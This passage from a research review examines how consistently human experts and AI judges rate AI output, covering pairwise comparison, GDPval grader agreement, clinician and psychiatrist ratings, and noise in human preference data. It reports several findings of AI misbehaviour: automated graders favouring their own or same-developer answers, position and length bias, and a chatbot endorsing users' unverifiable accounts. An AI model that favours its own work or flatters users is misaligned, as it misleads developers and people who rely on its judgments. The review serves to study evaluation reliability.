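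The platform Digital Assess made its pairing less adaptive in response to such findings, and No More Marking stopped developing an adaptive version. Hamilton and Tawn think this gives up a real gain in efficiency. They propose a statistical correction that, in simulations, removes most of the bias.

The SSR can be too high even with random pairing. *On the Bias and Stability* notes that this can happen when judges have different ideas of quality, because the model assumes that each essay has one true strength for all judges.

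### Choices that go in circles

A judge who compares reports in pairs may contradict herself by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. This can't happen if she scores each report once. In 1940, the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed a way to measure how often such contradictions occur when a judge compares every possible pair.

Suppose she compares five reports:

| Report | Beats | Wins |
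|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 3 |
| B | C, D, E | 3 |
| C | D, E | 2 |
| D | E | 1 |
| E | A | 1 |

Five reports form ten groups of three. In a group without a circle, exactly one report beats the other two. A report with $w$ wins beats both others in $w(w-1)/2$ groups, which gives 3 for A, 3 for B, 1 for C and none for D or E. That makes 7 groups without a circle, so the other 3 are circular. In each of these, A beats one of B, C and D, that report beats E, and E beats A.

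For an odd number of items $n$, the largest possible number of circles is $(n^3-n)/24$, which is 5 here. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistence is

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{24d}{n^3-n}$$

where $d$ is the number of circles. The judge gets 1 − 3/5, or 0.4. But a single verdict caused all three circles. If she had picked A over E, her choices would have formed a perfect ranking and the coefficient would have been 1.

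The coefficient also doesn't correct for chance. A judge who compared five items by flipping a coin for each pair would average 0.5 and would get a perfect 1 about 12% of the time. With so few items, we can't learn much about a judge's consistency from a score of either 0.4 or 1.

Some circles have a cause other than random error. In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people pairs from five gambles, which ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. The odds of neighbouring gambles differed by only 1 in 24, so people could ignore the difference and take the larger prize. The difference in odds between the first and last gambles was obvious, and people took the better odds. They repeated this circle over several sessions. Tversky had selected these eight students from 18 because they seemed prone to such choices, so his experiment shows that systematic circles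 exist but not how common they are. An expert comparing research reports might similarly ignore small differences in accuracy but not large ones.

Software can remove circles by adjusting a judge's choices, but the result may be no closer to what she values. Linares (2009), in *Are inconsistent decisions better?*, tested this with graduate students who made decisions involving several criteria. Removing the circles did not make the results represent the students' preferences any better, and Linares concluded that it may not be worth the effort.

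Circles in AI judges' comparisons seem to come mostly from indecision. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) tested small models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral on two collections of texts. Models that changed their verdict more often when the texts swapped places also produced more circles (a correlation of 0.93 across judges). Gemma-3-4B produced far more circles than GPT-5.4-nano, but its ranking was not significantly further from human ratings, so counting circles is a poor way to choose a judge.

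### Asking how much better

A pairwise comparison shows which of two items is better but not by how much. Nuño Sempere, of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, wanted to measure the difference. He asked six researchers from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, to value 15 research documents. He hoped to create a common unit of research value that could help funders choose between projects.

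Each researcher spent one to two hours using an app to compare documents two at a time, estimating how many times as valuable one was as the other. The app chose pairs in a way that made circular preferences impossible. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* was the reference document, with a value of 1. Sempere valued each other document by following different chains of comparisons back to the reference and taking the geometric mean of the results. For example, if three chains made a document 60, 20 and 25 times as valuable as the reference, its value would be about 31.

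The researchers ranked the documents in fairly similar orders but disagreed greatly about how much more valuable one was than another. Fin Moorhouse rated the most valuable document about 100,000 times as valuable as the least valuable (5.1 orders of magnitude), while Gavin Leech's ratio was about four trillion (12.6 orders of magnitude). The average range across the researchers was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

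They also contradicted their own ratios. Misha Yagudin valued document M at twice L, L at 100 times K, and K at twice J, which makes M worth 400 times J. When he compared M and J directly, he valued M at 33 times J. Leech took particular care to be consistent and mostly was, but one of his ratios was 10 when calculated one way and 50,000 when calculated another.

A wide range can be reasonable. One reader pointed out that a short wiki entry might have 100,000 times fewer readers than a famous book, concern a question that matters 1,000 times less and contain 1,000 times fewer new ideas. Those differences alone would make it eleven orders of magnitude less valuable. Some participants were also unsure what "value" meant, and Sempere thinks more time would have helped. Even so, the results made him doubt that either individual or average estimates were a good guide to the truth, and he decided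 to improve the method before building on it.

Asking for a ratio brings back the problem that comparison was supposed to solve, which is that people use different scales. A researcher needs a scale to say that one document is 100 times as valuable as another, and Moorhouse and Leech used very different ones. Their rankings, which don't depend on a scale, were much more similar.

### AI judges that score and compare

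AI judges have the same choice of methods, and researchers can run them thousands of times. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, looked at how reliably they can tell AI systems apart. Suppose one AI judge scores the answers of many systems to the same questions. More questions reduce random error, but they can't remove the judge's own leanings towards particular systems, which a different judge might not share. This sets a ceiling on reliability:

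$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{\text{variance between systems}}{\text{variance between systems} + \text{variance from judges' leanings}}$$

When current AI judges scored answers from 0 to 5, the ceiling was between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the set of questions. When AI judges compared each system's answers with those of a fixed opponent, GPT-4o-mini, the ceiling was 0.986. The leanings probably include differences in how judges use the scale, because a judge who spreads her scores widely makes the gaps between systems look bigger. Choosing between two answers removes that difference.

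The comparison test covered 11 systems instead of 42, ranging from very weak to fairly strong. Without the oldest ones, the ceiling was still between 0.95 and 0.97, but the lowest plausible value was 0.82, which overlaps with the results for scoring. Better scoring instructions also raised the ceiling for scores on one set of questions, from 0.62 to 0.80. They included a more specific template, a scale from 1 to 10 and model answers for some questions.

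Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, had the same two AI judges both score and compare the same replies. The judges assessed how comforting or challenging the advice was in six replies to each of 300 personal situations. When they scored each reply separately, they agreed 75% of the time on which of two replies was closer to a human adviser's approach. When they compared each reply directly with the human's, agreement rose to 88%.

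For research papers, the advantage of comparison may come more from avoiding miscalibrated scores than from recognising the better paper. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) describes an earlier study in which comparison picked out more highly cited papers than scoring did, but most of the scores were 6 or 7, which left little room to separate papers. In the 2026 study, recalibrating the results removed the advantage. The AI had ranked the papers about as well by scoring as by comparing, but its scores were miscalibrated.

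### What comparison loses

If two AI systems each propose a dangerous dose of a drug, a doctor who compares the plans will still pick one as better. More comparisons between bad plans wouldn't reveal the danger, because the result depends only on how the plans differ. Comparing each system with a fixed opponent helps, since one that usually beats GPT-4o-mini is at least better than a familiar system. But when safety is at stake, someone also has to judge whether each plan is acceptable on its own.

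A winner may also be barely better than the loser. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models compared pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times per pair, and also scored each answer 50 times. The average scores differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, but the judges still picked winners when comparing. On average, 13.6% of verdicts contradicted the judge's own majority verdict. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice can exaggerate weak or nonexistent differences.

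The comparisons may instead have picked up real differences that the scores missed. The answers scored about 9.3 and 9.4 on average, which left little room at the top of the scale to show a difference. On about three in ten questions, a judge gave the same verdict all 50 times, perhaps because of such a difference, or because it favoured whichever answer came first. Yagubyan describes the order as random but also treats answer A as the one shown first, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

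Anand measured position bias by running every comparison in both orders. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and for one system the difference was 25 points. In 53 published comparisons that Anand collected, the median claimed improvement was 7.0 points, so an unlucky order could hide a typical improvement or create a false one. Showing each pair in both orders cancels the average effect, but only about 16% of the papers in Anand's audit reported controlling for order. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, most of the position bias occurred on close pairs, which are the pairs where a competition or an AI developer most needs a careful verdict.

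Length bias is harder to deal with than position bias, because swapping two answers doesn't change which one is longer. Earlier studies that Yagubyan reviews found that AI judges favour long answers and are swayed by formatting such as bullet points. If every judge prefers longer answers, their comparisons will show high agreement and produce a very reliable scale that partly measures length.

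## How well do experts agree when they judge the work of AI?

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, comes closest to answering this question. It tests AI systems on paid work from 44 occupations, including lawyers, software developers, nurses and film editors. Professionals wrote the tasks from their own experience and supplied a finished piece of work for each one. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii turns written steps and screenshots into a guide for colleagues. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours.

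Other people from the same occupation then compared the professional's work with an AI system's. They saw the task, its files and the two pieces of work without labels, and they picked the better one or called a tie. These were pairwise judgments, and slow ones. A grader needed 109 minutes on average the first time she judged a given task. (The professionals who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience. OpenAI recruited additional experts to do the grading.)

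The graders could sometimes guess which work came from an AI system. Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok, and OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes.

Seven AI models each attempted 220 tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt, which comes to nearly 14,000 comparisons. On average, two graders agreed 71% of the time.

### What the 71% means

Patwardhan and colleagues turn each verdict into a number $H$, which is 1 if the grader prefers the AI's work, 0 if she prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is then

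$$\text{agreement} = 1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

A pair of graders scores 1 if they make the same choice, 0 if they make opposite choices, and 0.5 if one picks a winner and the other calls a tie. If three graders answer "AI", "AI" and "tie", the three pairs score 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so agreement on that piece of work is the average, 67%.

Giving half credit for ties makes little difference to the score graders could reach by luck. Graders who called a tie a fifth of the time and otherwise flipped a coin would score 52%, compared with 50% if they never called a tie.

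How often the AI wins matters much more, because graders will often agree by chance when most verdicts go the same way. The table shows how often graders would agree, ignoring ties, if they guessed at random but picked the AI as often as they usually do. The last row uses a newer result from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, which counts ties as wins.

| Model | How often it won | Agreement by guessing |
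|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 78% |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 59% |
| o3 | 35.2% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 74% |

Patwardhan and colleagues report that graders agreed most about the weakest models, which they attribute to weak work being easier to tell apart from a professional's. That is surely part of the reason, and judges in other studies also agree more about pairs that are far apart in quality than about close ones. But the table suggests that agreement would have fallen as the models improved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 even if the graders had been guessing throughout.

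We can use the same calculation to put the 71% on a scale like kappa's. If guessing would produce between 50% and 60% agreement across the seven models, the chance-corrected figure is between about 0.27 and 0.42. Patwardhan and colleagues don't report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha because they consider these less suitable for ordered verdicts (loss, tie, win). This isn't a strong reason, since alpha and weighted kappa can both treat a tie against a win as a smaller disagreement than a loss against a win.

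AI systems have improved a lot since the 71% was measured. The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. By the time of a 2026 conference poster on *GDPval*, the top model had reached about 74%, and OpenAI later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agreement between graders was probably at its lowest when AI and human work were about equally good, and it may since have risen again. If so, graders would be agreeing more because the AI usually wins, and the rise wouldn't show that they had become better at spotting the cases where it shouldn't.

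Developers now most need comparisons between two strong AI systems, which would be a harder test of expert agreement. The GDPval graders' 71% agreement rate probably overstates how often experts would agree on these, because it includes many comparisons with weak models.

### A second opinion on GPT-5's losses

OpenAI also took work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's and showed it to new graders from the same occupation. In 23% of their ratings, the new graders disagreed with the first grader and said GPT-5's work was better. They called about 3% of the losing work catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, and about 26% bad. The most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but not as good as the human's.

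At first sight, 23% seems lower than it should be, given that graders disagreed 29% of the time overall. But the 29% includes disagreements in both directions. If GPT-5 loses 61% of its comparisons and graders disagree on 29%, a second grader should overturn about 24% of the losses, which is almost exactly what happened. (This ignores ties again.)

The new graders may have been reluctant to overrule a colleague. To do so, they had to choose an option worded as a disagreement with the original grader, so they knew what the first verdict had been. Graders who didn't know it might have overturned more verdicts.

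Unclear instructions probably don't explain much of the disagreement, because graders rated 89% of the tasks as well specified. Differences in taste may explain more. Claude's work stood out for its layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and doing calculations. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced originally contained stray black squares. Two accountants could consistently disagree about such a file if one cared most about the numbers and the other about how it would look to a client.

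### An automated grader comes close

OpenAI also built an automated grader, based on GPT-5, which agreed with the human graders 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than they agreed with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues explain in another version of the paper that the automated grader's input included a rubric, unlike the instructions described for the human graders.

The gap varied between models. The automated grader agreed with people less when it judged capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect with evidence that AI models favour their own answers. A grader that agrees with people 66% of the time on average can therefore still be biased towards particular models. OpenAI still recommends human graders and excludes 12 of the 220 tasks from automated grading, some because they require internet access or programming languages that the grader can't run.

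### Research reports and early chatbots

The professionals in GDPval may have agreed with each other only as often as the five experts who ranked AI-written research reports for Hwang and colleagues. The five experts' reported agreement was lower, at 55.0%, but GDPval gives half credit for ties. Scored that way, the five experts' agreement could be as high as 77.5%.

Earlier studies found similar levels of agreement. In OpenAI's 2020 work on training AI to summarise text, researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, as did the contractors whose choices trained InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time when comparing replies from an early assistant. These people were judging short texts from much weaker systems, so the figures don't show that experts today would agree equally often about a legal brief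 or a financial model.

### Medical answers with missing information

A doctor who checks an AI's medical advice often has to decide whether it is acceptable, not just whether it is better than another answer. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tests how well clinicians agree on what is acceptable, using conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark for AI systems.

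Afrasyab cut off the second half of the user's last message in 50 conversations and had four AI systems respond. A good answer would point out that information was missing, ask for it, or at least express suitable uncertainty, rather than respond confidently and definitively as though the patient had explained everything. Two independent clinicians judged 50 of the 200 answers without knowing which system had written them.

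They agreed on 37 of the 50 answers (74%), and kappa was 0.47. With so few answers, the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.68.

The disagreements went mostly in one direction. The stricter clinician approved 26 answers and the more lenient one approved 35. Since they disagreed on 13 answers, the lenient clinician must have approved 11 that the stricter one rejected, and the stricter one must have approved two that the lenient one rejected. This looks much more like level noise than random error. With these approval rates, the two clinicians could have agreed on at most 82% of the answers.

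The clinicians approved 52% and 70% of the answers, so their labels were not very lopsided. Gwet's AC1, an alternative measure that is less sensitive to lopsided labels, was only slightly higher than kappa, at 0.50. Lopsided labels therefore don't seem to explain much of why kappa is modest, though Afrasyab suggests they are part of the reason.

A third rater shows how much depends on who the experts are. Afrasyab, who is also a physician, labelled the same answers and matched the stricter clinician on 47 of 50, for a kappa of 0.88. Agreement with the more lenient clinician gave a kappa of 0.59. The same task and the same 50 answers therefore produced kappas of 0.47, 0.59 and 0.88, depending on which two people we compare. Many studies of expert agreement have only two raters, so each of them reports just one draw from a range like this. (Afrasyab designed the test and so isn't an independent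 rater, which the paper acknowledges.)

Some of the cases were also badly formed. The answers came from 33 different shortened conversations, 24 of which broke off mid-word. By Afrasyab's own count, 14 could still be answered without the missing part, and 7 were administrative or rewriting tasks, for which uncertainty isn't really the right standard. But these flaws don't explain the difference in strictness. On the 28 answers to clinical questions that did lack important information, the strict clinician approved 46% and the lenient one 68%, a slightly larger gap than before.

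### AI judges were more lenient than the clinicians

Afrasyab also had four AI models judge all 200 answers. Pairs of models agreed 88% of the time on average, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.65, so they agreed with each other more than the two independent clinicians did. But on the 50 answers that people had also judged, the models approved between 66% and 84%, and all four were significantly more lenient than the strict clinician. Only GPT-5.5 was also clearly more lenient than the other clinician.

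All four AI judges approved 31 of the answers, but the strict clinician rejected eight of these and the lenient one rejected five. A hospital that relied on unanimous AI judges would have accepted the answers the clinicians rejected, although the clinicians didn't always agree on which answers were unsafe.

The choice of AI judge also changed the systems' safety ranking. GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own answers, while the other three judges approved 70% of them on average. Part of the gap arises because GPT-5.5 was lenient with all the systems' answers. After allowing for that, it still approved its own answers about 11 percentage points more often than expected, but with only 50 answers this could be chance. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it ranked second-safest of the four systems. With all four judges, it ranked third, and stayed third when Afrasyab dropped any one of them.

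### Comforting is easier to recognise than agreeing

How well experts agree can depend on exactly what they are looking for. In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme scored GPT-5.6's replies to people who had posted about their problems on Reddit. Both raters scored the same 60 replies in three respects.

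The experts scored how much each reply soothed the user, for example by acknowledging her feelings. They also scored whether it offered her another way of seeing the situation, which the researchers call reframing, and whether it endorsed her account. If a woman writes that her sister forgot her birthday on purpose, a reply that says this must have hurt is soothing, while one that agrees it was deliberate endorses a claim that the AI has no way of knowing is true.

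For each aspect, raters judged three specific behaviours. They recorded whether each behaviour was present and, if it was, rated its strength from 1 to 4. The researchers averaged the three scores and measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large differences more heavily than small ones.

| What raters scored | Kappa, two trained raters | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.58 to 0.90 |
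| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.39 to 0.85 |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.04 to 0.64 |

The ranges overlap, so the differences are less certain than they look, but the order makes sense. Raters can see comforting phrases directly in the text. To recognise endorsement, they have to separate sympathy for a person's feelings from agreement with that person's version of events, and warm replies often mix the two.

The 0.40 may overstate how well raters would agree in everyday use. Endorsing behaviours were less common than the others, so Chi and colleagues chose replies with a wide spread of endorsement. As with wines and grant applications, judges agree more easily when the items vary more. In an ordinary sample, where fewer replies show strong endorsement, the same two raters might well agree less.

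Lay people agreed far less. The researchers asked 94 American adults to score a larger set of 90 replies on a simplified version of the same form, with about three people judging each reply. The intraclass correlation, closely related to this kind of weighted kappa, was 0.29 for soothing, 0.27 for reframing and 0.08 for endorsing. Both trained raters marked an endorsing behaviour as present in 30 cases, and a majority of lay raters did so in only 18 of them.

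This matters for training on ordinary users' preferences. GPT-5.6 endorsed more and reframed less when it played a friend than when it played a therapist. Lay people rated the two versions about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4), so a developer who looked only at helpfulness would not have noticed the difference in behavior.

Two AI judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, agreed on endorsement at 0.75, and each agreed with the average of the trained raters' scores at about 0.64. The trained raters agreed with each other at 0.40, but this doesn't mean the AI judges were better at judging endorsement, because the average of two people's scores is easier to match than either person's alone, as Chi and colleagues point out. If we treat the 0.40 as a correlation, even a perfect judge of what the two raters have in common would correlate with their average at only about 0.76.

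### The figures side by side

The table sets out the studies in which experts judged AI output, along with one in which scientists judged human research papers.

| What experts judged | Experts per item | Items | Kind of verdict | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI against human work in 44 occupations | 3 | 220 tasks, 7 models | Pairwise | 71%, with half credit for ties |
| AI-written research reports | From a pool of 5 | Sets of 3 reports | Pairwise, from rankings | 55.0%, with no credit for ties |
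| Medical answers with missing information | 2 | 50 answers | Acceptable or not | 74%, kappa 0.47 |
| Emotional support | 2 | 60 replies | Scores | Weighted kappa 0.40 to 0.80 |
| Human research papers on a virus and breast cancer | 3, from a pool of 7 | 24 papers | Multiple choice | Alpha 0.34 |

The last row gives some reason to doubt that AI output is unusually hard to judge. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, specialists in oncology, virology and related fields answered multiple-choice questions about published papers, such as whether a paper's evidence met a particular criterion for showing that a microbe causes cancer. Their agreement (an alpha of 0.34) was lower than most of the chance-corrected figures for AI output, although alpha and kappa can differ, and the questions were very different.

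The same specialists appear much more consistent by another measure. At least two of the three gave the same answer to 310 of 336 questions, or 92%. The researchers took this as evidence that alpha was misleading and designed their own measures instead. But two of three people will often agree by chance. With two options, at least two of the three must agree, and with four options they would do so 62.5% of the time by guessing. The 92% is better than that, but by less than it seems.

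GDPval is by far the largest of these studies, but even there we know only how often the graders agreed, not which of them was right. The medical and emotional support figures come from two people each, so we can't tell from them how well typical doctors or counsellors would agree.

### Judging the same output twice

When two GDPval graders disagree, they may have different standards, or one of them may have chosen differently than she would on another day. Telling which is the case would require giving the same grader the same pair again. Repeating a comparison is time-consuming when the first one takes 109 minutes, and there is little evidence of this kind about experts judging AI output. The studies below measured self-consistency or something close to it, but none of their participants were judging as domain experts.

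In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants recruited online compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. The same model wrote both answers, but only one drew on stored information about the user. When ten people repeated the comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, they made the same choice 68.0% of the time.

A person who has a usual favourite in each pair and picks it with 80% probability each time would repeat 68% of her choices. By the same calculation, that probability would be about 85% for the choices people had first marked "much better" and 71% for those marked "slightly better".

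A person counts as inconsistent if she first preferred A and then said the two responses were about the same, so the 32% of choices outside the 68% can include ties as well as reversals. People called ties in 18% of the judgments in the main study. If they had answered at random the second time, but called ties at that rate, they would have matched about 41% of their first choices.

On the other hand, these pairs were probably easier to judge than most, because an AI model had screened each participant's 100 candidate pairs and kept the 15 with the largest differences that came from the stored information. People might change their minds more often when judging two typical answers from the same model. Some participants may also have remembered their first choice, which would make them look more consistent than they were. With only 75 pairs from ten people, the true figure could easily be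 ten points higher or lower.

Because of this result, the researchers excluded slight preferences from their study, which left 291 clear preferences out of 821 judgments. This gives a cleaner test of whether a reward model can predict what people want, but it also removes the close cases, where prediction is hardest.

### The same greeting scored 10, 50 and 100

Few collections of human feedback repeat items on purpose, but some contain accidental repeats. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two such collections for cases where the same person had scored nearly identical material more than once. In PRISM, people scored AI responses, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful a request to an AI would be. In both, they scored single items rather than comparing pairs, on a scale of about 100 points. The researchers counted two scores as inconsistent if they were at least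 15 points apart.

By this standard, people were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where a person gave inconsistent scores to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. The two scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers judged that in 25 of these cases the person had no real preference to report. For example, one person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to an AI that answered "Hello" with a friendly greeting and an offer of help. In another 14 cases, the person seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. These labels are the researchers' interpretation, since nobody asked the participants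 why their scores had changed.

The 19.9% may be too low. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the two scores differed by 23.7 points on average across all 683 PRISM pairs. If four-fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the other fifth would have to differ by at least 59 points on average, far more than the 35 points in the identical cases. At least one of these numbers is probably wrong. They report that the median participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs, which would be easier to explain if the overall share were higher than 19.9%.

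The 35.7% for PluriHarms has a different problem, because many of the paired requests were similar but not equivalent. For 392 of the 673 pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues themselves thought that one request should get a higher harm score than the other, so a gap of 15 points could be perfectly reasonable. The other 281 pairs had the same meaning in different words. People's scores for these differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One participant scored two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. (The breakdown for the non-equivalent pairs implies more large gaps than the total of 240 allows, so these figures need some caution too.)

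Participants who were more consistent than the median also rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the others did. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency leans towards permissiveness, rather than being only random error that averages out.

The scale itself could produce some of this pattern. A participant who thinks almost every request is very harmful will give scores close to 100, which leaves little room for two of them to be 15 points apart, so she will look consistent. Someone who uses the middle of the scale can vary in both directions, so the same uncertainty would produce more visible inconsistency. If that is the main cause, removing inconsistent participants would mostly remove people with moderate views, and the harm scores would rise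 without becoming more accurate.

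## When experts disagree, is someone wrong?

Suppose two doctors check an AI system's advice about a painkiller, and one approves it while the other rejects it. The doctor who approved it may have misread 500 milligrams as 50, which she would correct if she looked again, or she may not know that the drug is dangerous for people with kidney disease. Or both doctors may understand the advice but disagree about whether an AI should ever suggest a dose without sending the patient to a doctor.

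A doctor who made a slip can correct it by looking again, but one who lacks knowledge needs training or more information about the patient. If the doctors have different standards, more care and knowledge may not bring them any closer to agreement, and someone has to decide which standard the AI should follow.

Experts may disagree because they lack information they need, which isn't always their fault. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether AI answers met specific criteria. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the user's question was ambiguous or left out information, compared with 13.2% of cases with no such problem. When the medicine was uncertain, they disagreed on only 13.4%, perhaps because they could agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty. Fuller questions would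 therefore prevent some disagreement, but the type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) argue that their experts disagreed because they applied different standards. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary people with problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction, and collected 360 responses from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the scoring scales and practising on examples, then separately scored every response from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight criteria.

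| What they scored | ICC | A's average | B's average | C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical advice | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
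| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Researchers usually call an ICC below 0.40 poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the figures, but only to between 0.22 and 0.56.

Jafari and colleagues report that three psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, although responses about hallucinations were slightly more contested than those about suicide. A score for a response about suicidal thoughts was 0.60 points from the psychiatrists' average, compared with 0.46 points for ADHD. This gap is small, and their significance test compares a topic near the top of a list of ten with the one at the bottom, which makes a chance difference look more impressive. Better evidence is that seven of the ten most contested responses concerned suicide or self-harm, although these topics made up only a fifth of the set.

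In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different approach. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and usually passed it if it couldn't. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make them close the chat. C emphasised culture and context. Because an AI can't know how isolated a user is or whom they might consult, C gave high marks for boundaries only when a response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

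Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled and that better calibration couldn't resolve it. The scores partly support this. C gave a 2 for boundaries to 332 of the 360 responses, which looks like a rule rather than carelessness. But someone who gives nearly everything the same score can't agree with anyone about which responses are better, so the ICC would be low even if A and B ranked the responses identically. Differences in strictness lower it further. By a rough calculation from the published averages, three equally strict psychiatrists with the same remaining scatter would have had an ICC of 0.2 to 0.3 for boundaries, which is still poor.

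Some of the other evidence is weaker than it seems. C gave a 2 for boundaries in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4, but C gave a 2 in 92% of all cases. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as one psychiatrist scoring high when the others scored low. But alpha can be negative just because some raters are much stricter than others, and the slightly positive ICC doesn't suggest that the psychiatrists ranked the responses in opposite orders.

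The researchers also say that C saw the most potential for harm, which would fit C's strictness elsewhere. But on the printed scale a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 mean that C considered the responses less harmful than the other experts did. Averages this close to 5 also suggest that most responses were similarly safe, which would lower the ICCs for harm.

With only three psychiatrists, we can't separate the effect of clinical philosophy on the scores from other differences between the psychiatrists. Any three people asked to explain their scores might describe three different philosophies. None of the psychiatrists scored the same response twice, so we don't know how much of their disagreement was random error.

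### What a clearer rule can settle

The argument over boundaries may have been partly about the instructions. The scale required a "clear role statement" for a 4, and C may have read that more literally than A did. If they had agreed on a rule about reminders in advance, their scores would probably have been closer.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested a form that contains such a rule. If a chatbot doesn't remind the user that it is an AI, the form counts this as less than ideal but unlikely to cause harm. Six clinicians used the form's 30 items to judge 90 simulated conversations, many of them with users at risk of suicide, and three clinicians rated each conversation. Alpha was 0.77. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that clinicians using an earlier version of the scoring guide gave matching ratings only 36% to 48% of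 the time, depending on the question.

The form probably explains only part of this agreement. The clinicians worked for the same company, had trained together and received feedback as they went along. The simulated users also ranged from no risk to immediate risk, which makes agreement easier. Even so, the result shows that clinicians can agree about how a chatbot should respond to suicide risk. When two of them disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

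But if C is right that isolated users need a reminder, clinicians who follow the form will agree with each other and still underrate the danger of omitting the reminder. The form's designers settled a question of standards by choosing an answer, and they at least published their choice, so other people can object to it.

### Bail judges with their own rules

In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In each case, the magistrate chose between releasing the defendant on a personal bond, which requires no payment up front, and requiring money bail.

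No two magistrates ruled on the same case, so the researchers matched cases on features such as age, offence and criminal record. A magistrate ruled the same way on two similar cases about 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed on similar cases only about 55% of the time. If the disagreement were all random error, the two figures would be about equal. The gap suggests that magistrates consistently follow different rules.

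The exact percentages should be read with caution. Manchanda and colleagues compare the 55% with the 50% expected from guessing. But magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, and two who refused at random at that rate would make the same decision 71% of the time. The 55% is lower than that, possibly because the analysis gives every pair of magistrates equal weight, although their caseloads and refusal rates differ.

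The researchers had also removed about 18% of the cases because no good simple model of the magistrate's decisions could predict them. Removing them makes each magistrate look more self-consistent and probably widens the gap. When they read the files for 100 of these cases, they found a reason every time. The reasons included form errors, charges in another county, and details of an assault that the data left out, so two cases that look alike in a database may be quite different in court.

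But other results also point to stable differences between magistrates. Models built to predict one magistrate's rulings were wrong on about 6% of that magistrate's own cases, but much more often on cases decided by two others. For some pairs of magistrates, the models disagreed mainly on particular kinds of cases. The models of Judges 4 and 7 predicted opposite rulings in 305 of 326 family assault cases where the defendant was 24 or younger and had at most one earlier warrant.

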